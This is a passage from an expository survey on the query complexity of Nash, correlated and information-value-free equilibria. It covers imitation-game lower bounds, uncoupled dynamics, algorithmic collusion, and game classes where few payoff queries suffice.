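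The last step turns the function f into an imitation game with two groups of n players. Each player picks a number from the grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. Let a be the list of the first group's picks and b the list of the second group's. Player i of the first group receives 1 − (aᵢ − bᵢ)², and player i of the second group receives 1 − (bᵢ − fᵢ(a))², where fᵢ(a) is the i-th coordinate of f(a). The first player therefore tries to match bᵢ, and the second tries to match fᵢ(a).

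When the players randomise independently, player i of the first group expects

1 − (aᵢ − average of bᵢ)² − (variance of bᵢ).

The player can't influence the variance, so the best choice is the grid point closest to the average of bᵢ. In a well-supported equilibrium with a small enough error, the player uses only the two grid points on either side of that average. The same holds for the second group, so every player's number is nearly certain. The first group's numbers are then close to the second group's, which are close to f of the first group's, so the algorithm has found an approximate fixed point. For the constants 79 and 1/88, k = 3,608 is large enough, which gives the 3,609 actions. For the two-action version, Babichenko replaces each player with a row of 3,695 players who each point left or right, and reads the number from the place where two neighbours point at each other.

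This argument requires the players' choices to be independent. In the same imitation games, regret-based dynamics find an approximate correlated equilibrium with polynomially many queries. In a correlated equilibrium, a player's recommendation can contain information about what the partner will pick, so the numbers can vary widely while each player still predicts well.

### When players make rare mistakes

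An ordinary approximate Nash equilibrium allows each player to choose a terrible action with probability about ε. In a large game, some players will then almost certainly make such mistakes, which can distort everyone else's payoffs. One can repair an equilibrium by moving probability from bad actions to good ones, but each repair slightly changes the other players' payoffs. These changes add up over n players, so Babichenko's proof needs an error of order 1/n for ordinary equilibria.

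Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing each player with a group of 2m²·ln(n/ε) players, with the logarithm rounded up. Each member receives the payoff the original player would get for the same action if every other group played the action that most of its members choose. With 1,000 original players, two actions and ε = 0.01, a group has 96 members. In an approximate equilibrium of the new game, each member chooses a clearly worse action less than a quarter of the time, so the probability that at least half of the group does so is below one in 100,000. The groups' majority choices then yield a well-supported equilibrium of the original game without further queries. The exponent in their bound is n/log n because the new game has on the order of n log n players.

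The bounds also limit how fast dynamics can converge. Babichenko considers any dynamics in which k further pure queries per round are enough to compute all the players' next strategies. For regret matching, k is n·m. Such dynamics need at least 2^Ω(n)/k rounds to guarantee reaching a well-supported Nash equilibrium in every two-action game, because otherwise an algorithm could simulate them and find one with fewer queries than the bounds allow. If queries instead return expected payoffs with an error of up to δ, an algorithm can simulate each answer by sampling, so at least δ²·2^Ω(n) queries are still needed.

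### Uncoupled dynamics

A different argument rules out a class of dynamics even with unlimited time. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) describes play by a differential equation. The state is the list of all players' current mixed strategies, and the equation gives the rate at which each strategy changes. The theorem assumes the following.

- The dynamics are uncoupled, so a player's rate of change depends only on the state and the player's own payoff function.
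- The equation is continuously differentiable in the state.
- Each game in the family has exactly one Nash equilibrium. There, the matrix of derivatives of the rates of change, the Jacobian, has only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so small disturbances die out.

Under these conditions, no dynamics converge to the Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family, provided the family contains all games close to a certain example. The theorem applies even if the players aren't self-interested or don't respond sensibly to payoffs.

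One of Hart and Mas-Colell's two examples is a game due to James Jordan. Three players sit in a circle, and each has two actions and wants to choose a different one from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everybody plays 50–50. Suppose that player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, gets 1.04 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must play one action with probability 0.51, while players 2 and 3 still play 50–50.

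At this new equilibrium, player 1 must stop changing strategy. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so uncoupled dynamics must also keep player 1 still at the same state in the original game. The same holds for every value of player 1's probability close to ½. Near the original equilibrium, player 1's rate of change therefore doesn't depend on player 1's own probability, and the same is true for the other two players. The Jacobian has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

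The theorem does not rule out procedures that use randomness and memory. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that uncoupled procedures with random experimentation and two-period memory reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Other uncoupled procedures reach approximate mixed equilibria, but Babichenko describes all the known ones as forms of exhaustive search. The query bounds explain why a fast alternative is unlikely.

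### Correlation without valuable information

Some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria but give the players no useful information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if every player has a fixed action that gives as high a payoff as following the recommendations. Each player's external regret must then be exactly zero, whereas correlated equilibria in general allow it to be negative. In the approximate version, each player's swap regret is at most ε and external regret is at least −ε. The concept comes from a debate about pricing algorithms, which some laws and proposals would stop from exchanging information.

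Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, but Aumann's distribution for Chicken isn't. A driver who follows the mediator expects 5, while one who always yields or always dares expects 4⅔, so the recommendations are worth ⅓ to each driver. In the matching-pennies game with shared labels, the labels correlate the players' actions but have no value to either player, so the equilibrium is information-value-free without being a Nash equilibrium.

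The average of two information-value-free equilibria may not be information-value-free. If two players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, each way of matching is an information-value-free equilibrium, but a fair lottery over the two is not, because it pays 1 while any fixed action pays ½. A single linear program therefore can't describe all these equilibria. With the full payoff table, one can solve the usual program once for each combination of the players' possible best fixed actions, adding the corresponding linear conditions each time. There are mⁿ combinations, no more than the number of profiles in the table.

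Learning rules have more trouble. Hartline and colleagues consider a player with three actions facing an environment with two states.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 500 rounds** | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| **Last 500 rounds** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the player's rule keeps swap regret at zero whatever happens. The player must choose action 1 throughout the first half, because the first state might last forever, and so earns 250. In the second half, the player can choose action 1 at most 250 times, because after that replacing it with action 3 would have earned more overall. The player can't choose action 3 either, because replacing it with action 2 would increase the payoff. So the player chooses action 2 at least 250 times and earns at least 250 in total, while no fixed action earns more than 0. The player's average external regret is therefore at most −¼, so the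 record of play can't be close to information-value-free.

Hartline and colleagues extend this to games, with the other player's gradual learning in place of the changing environment. Their theorem covers opponents who use rules such as Hedge, which shift probability slowly between actions with nearly equal payoffs. It leaves open whether rules that change abruptly could do better.

In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (September 2026), Anagnostides and Zheng ruled out fast learning of information-value-free correlated equilibria in games with many players. For some constant ε and some constant number of actions, every randomised algorithm that finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of this kind with probability at least 2/3 needs 2^Ω(n) payoff queries, where n is the number of players.

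The proof uses the imitation game again. Suppose a player is recommended x, the target is y, and the payoff is 1 − (x − y)². In a correlated equilibrium, x must equal the average of y given x, up to the grid spacing. Without the recommendation, the player's best choice is the overall average of y. The advantage of hearing x equals the variance of x. For example, if a mediator recommends 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, and the target always matches the recommendation, then following it loses nothing. Always choosing 0.5 loses 0.09 on average, which is the variance of the recommendation. If the recommendation has no value, its variance must be zero, so the player always hears the same number.

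If both conditions hold up to an error of ε, the variance is at most 6ε + 1/k². Every player's number is then nearly constant, so the players' actions are nearly independent and their average numbers form an approximate fixed point of f. The numbers are only nearly constant on average, so small errors in many coordinates can add up. Anagnostides and Zheng therefore use a function by Rubinstein, for which it is hard to find even a point where the typical coordinate changes little.

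The exponential bound can hold only with three or more actions. Anagnostides and Zheng point out that Hedge never has negative external regret, so it finds information-value-free coarse correlated equilibria efficiently. In two-action games, its swap regret is also at most twice its external regret. The simulation with Hedge therefore finds information-value-free correlated equilibria of these games with few queries, apart from small sampling errors.

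### Games in which few queries find Nash equilibria

Special structure can make it possible to find Nash equilibria with few queries. In graphical games where each player has at most a constant number of neighbours, Fearnley and colleagues learn every payoff with polynomially many queries and then compute an equilibrium without further queries. They also study congestion games in which all n players travel between the same two points. If the network has no directed cycles, n queries per edge are enough, provided the algorithm may leave some players out of a query. For 1,000 drivers and 30 roads, that is 30,000 queries. If the players choose among m parallel links, log n + m queries suffice, up to factors logarithmic in m, so the algorithm doesn't need to learn all the costs.

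In a potential game, a single function of the profile, the potential, rises by exactly what any player gains from switching. If players switch one at a time, each gaining at least ε, the process ends after at most n/ε switches, because any two profiles are at most n switches apart and each switch changes the potential by at most 1. For fifty players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, this takes about 25,000 queries. Noam Nisan showed in 2009 that finding an exact pure equilibrium of a potential game can take almost 2ⁿ queries.

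In a Lipschitz game, no player can change another's payoff by more than λ. Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya showed that such games have an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in pure strategies whenever ε is at least λ√(8n·log(2mn)). *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* proves that a randomised algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in nλ/ε to find one. The proof replaces each player in a hard game with a large population, so that each individual has little influence. When λ = 1/n, the exponent is 1/ε, which does not depend on the number of players. For two-action games with this λ, an earlier randomised algorithm finds a ⅛-approximate Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, with a number of queries logarithmic in n.

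For two players with m actions each, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with a small constant error requires querying almost all m² entries of the payoff table. Fearnley and colleagues need only 2m − 1 queries for ε = ½. Their algorithm queries any one row to find the column player's best reply, then queries that column to find the row player's best reply. The column player always plays the chosen column, and the row player plays the first row and the best-reply row half the time each. Each player plays a best reply at least half the time, so neither has a regret above ½.

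### Queries and running time

The query lower bounds don't rely on any unproved assumption, but they apply only to algorithms that learn about the game by looking up payoffs. Goldberg and Roth's algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with polynomially many queries if the game belongs to a known class with descriptions of polynomial length. The games that hide a long random path therefore can't have such descriptions.

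Hardness results for games with short descriptions concern running time rather than the number of queries. For example, polynomially many queries completely reveal a polymatrix game in which every player has at most three neighbours, but finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with a small constant error is PPAD-hard. Anagnostides and Zheng prove the same hardness for information-value-free correlated equilibria in these games, with a larger constant number of actions. These results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if PPAD-hard problems have none, which nobody has proved.
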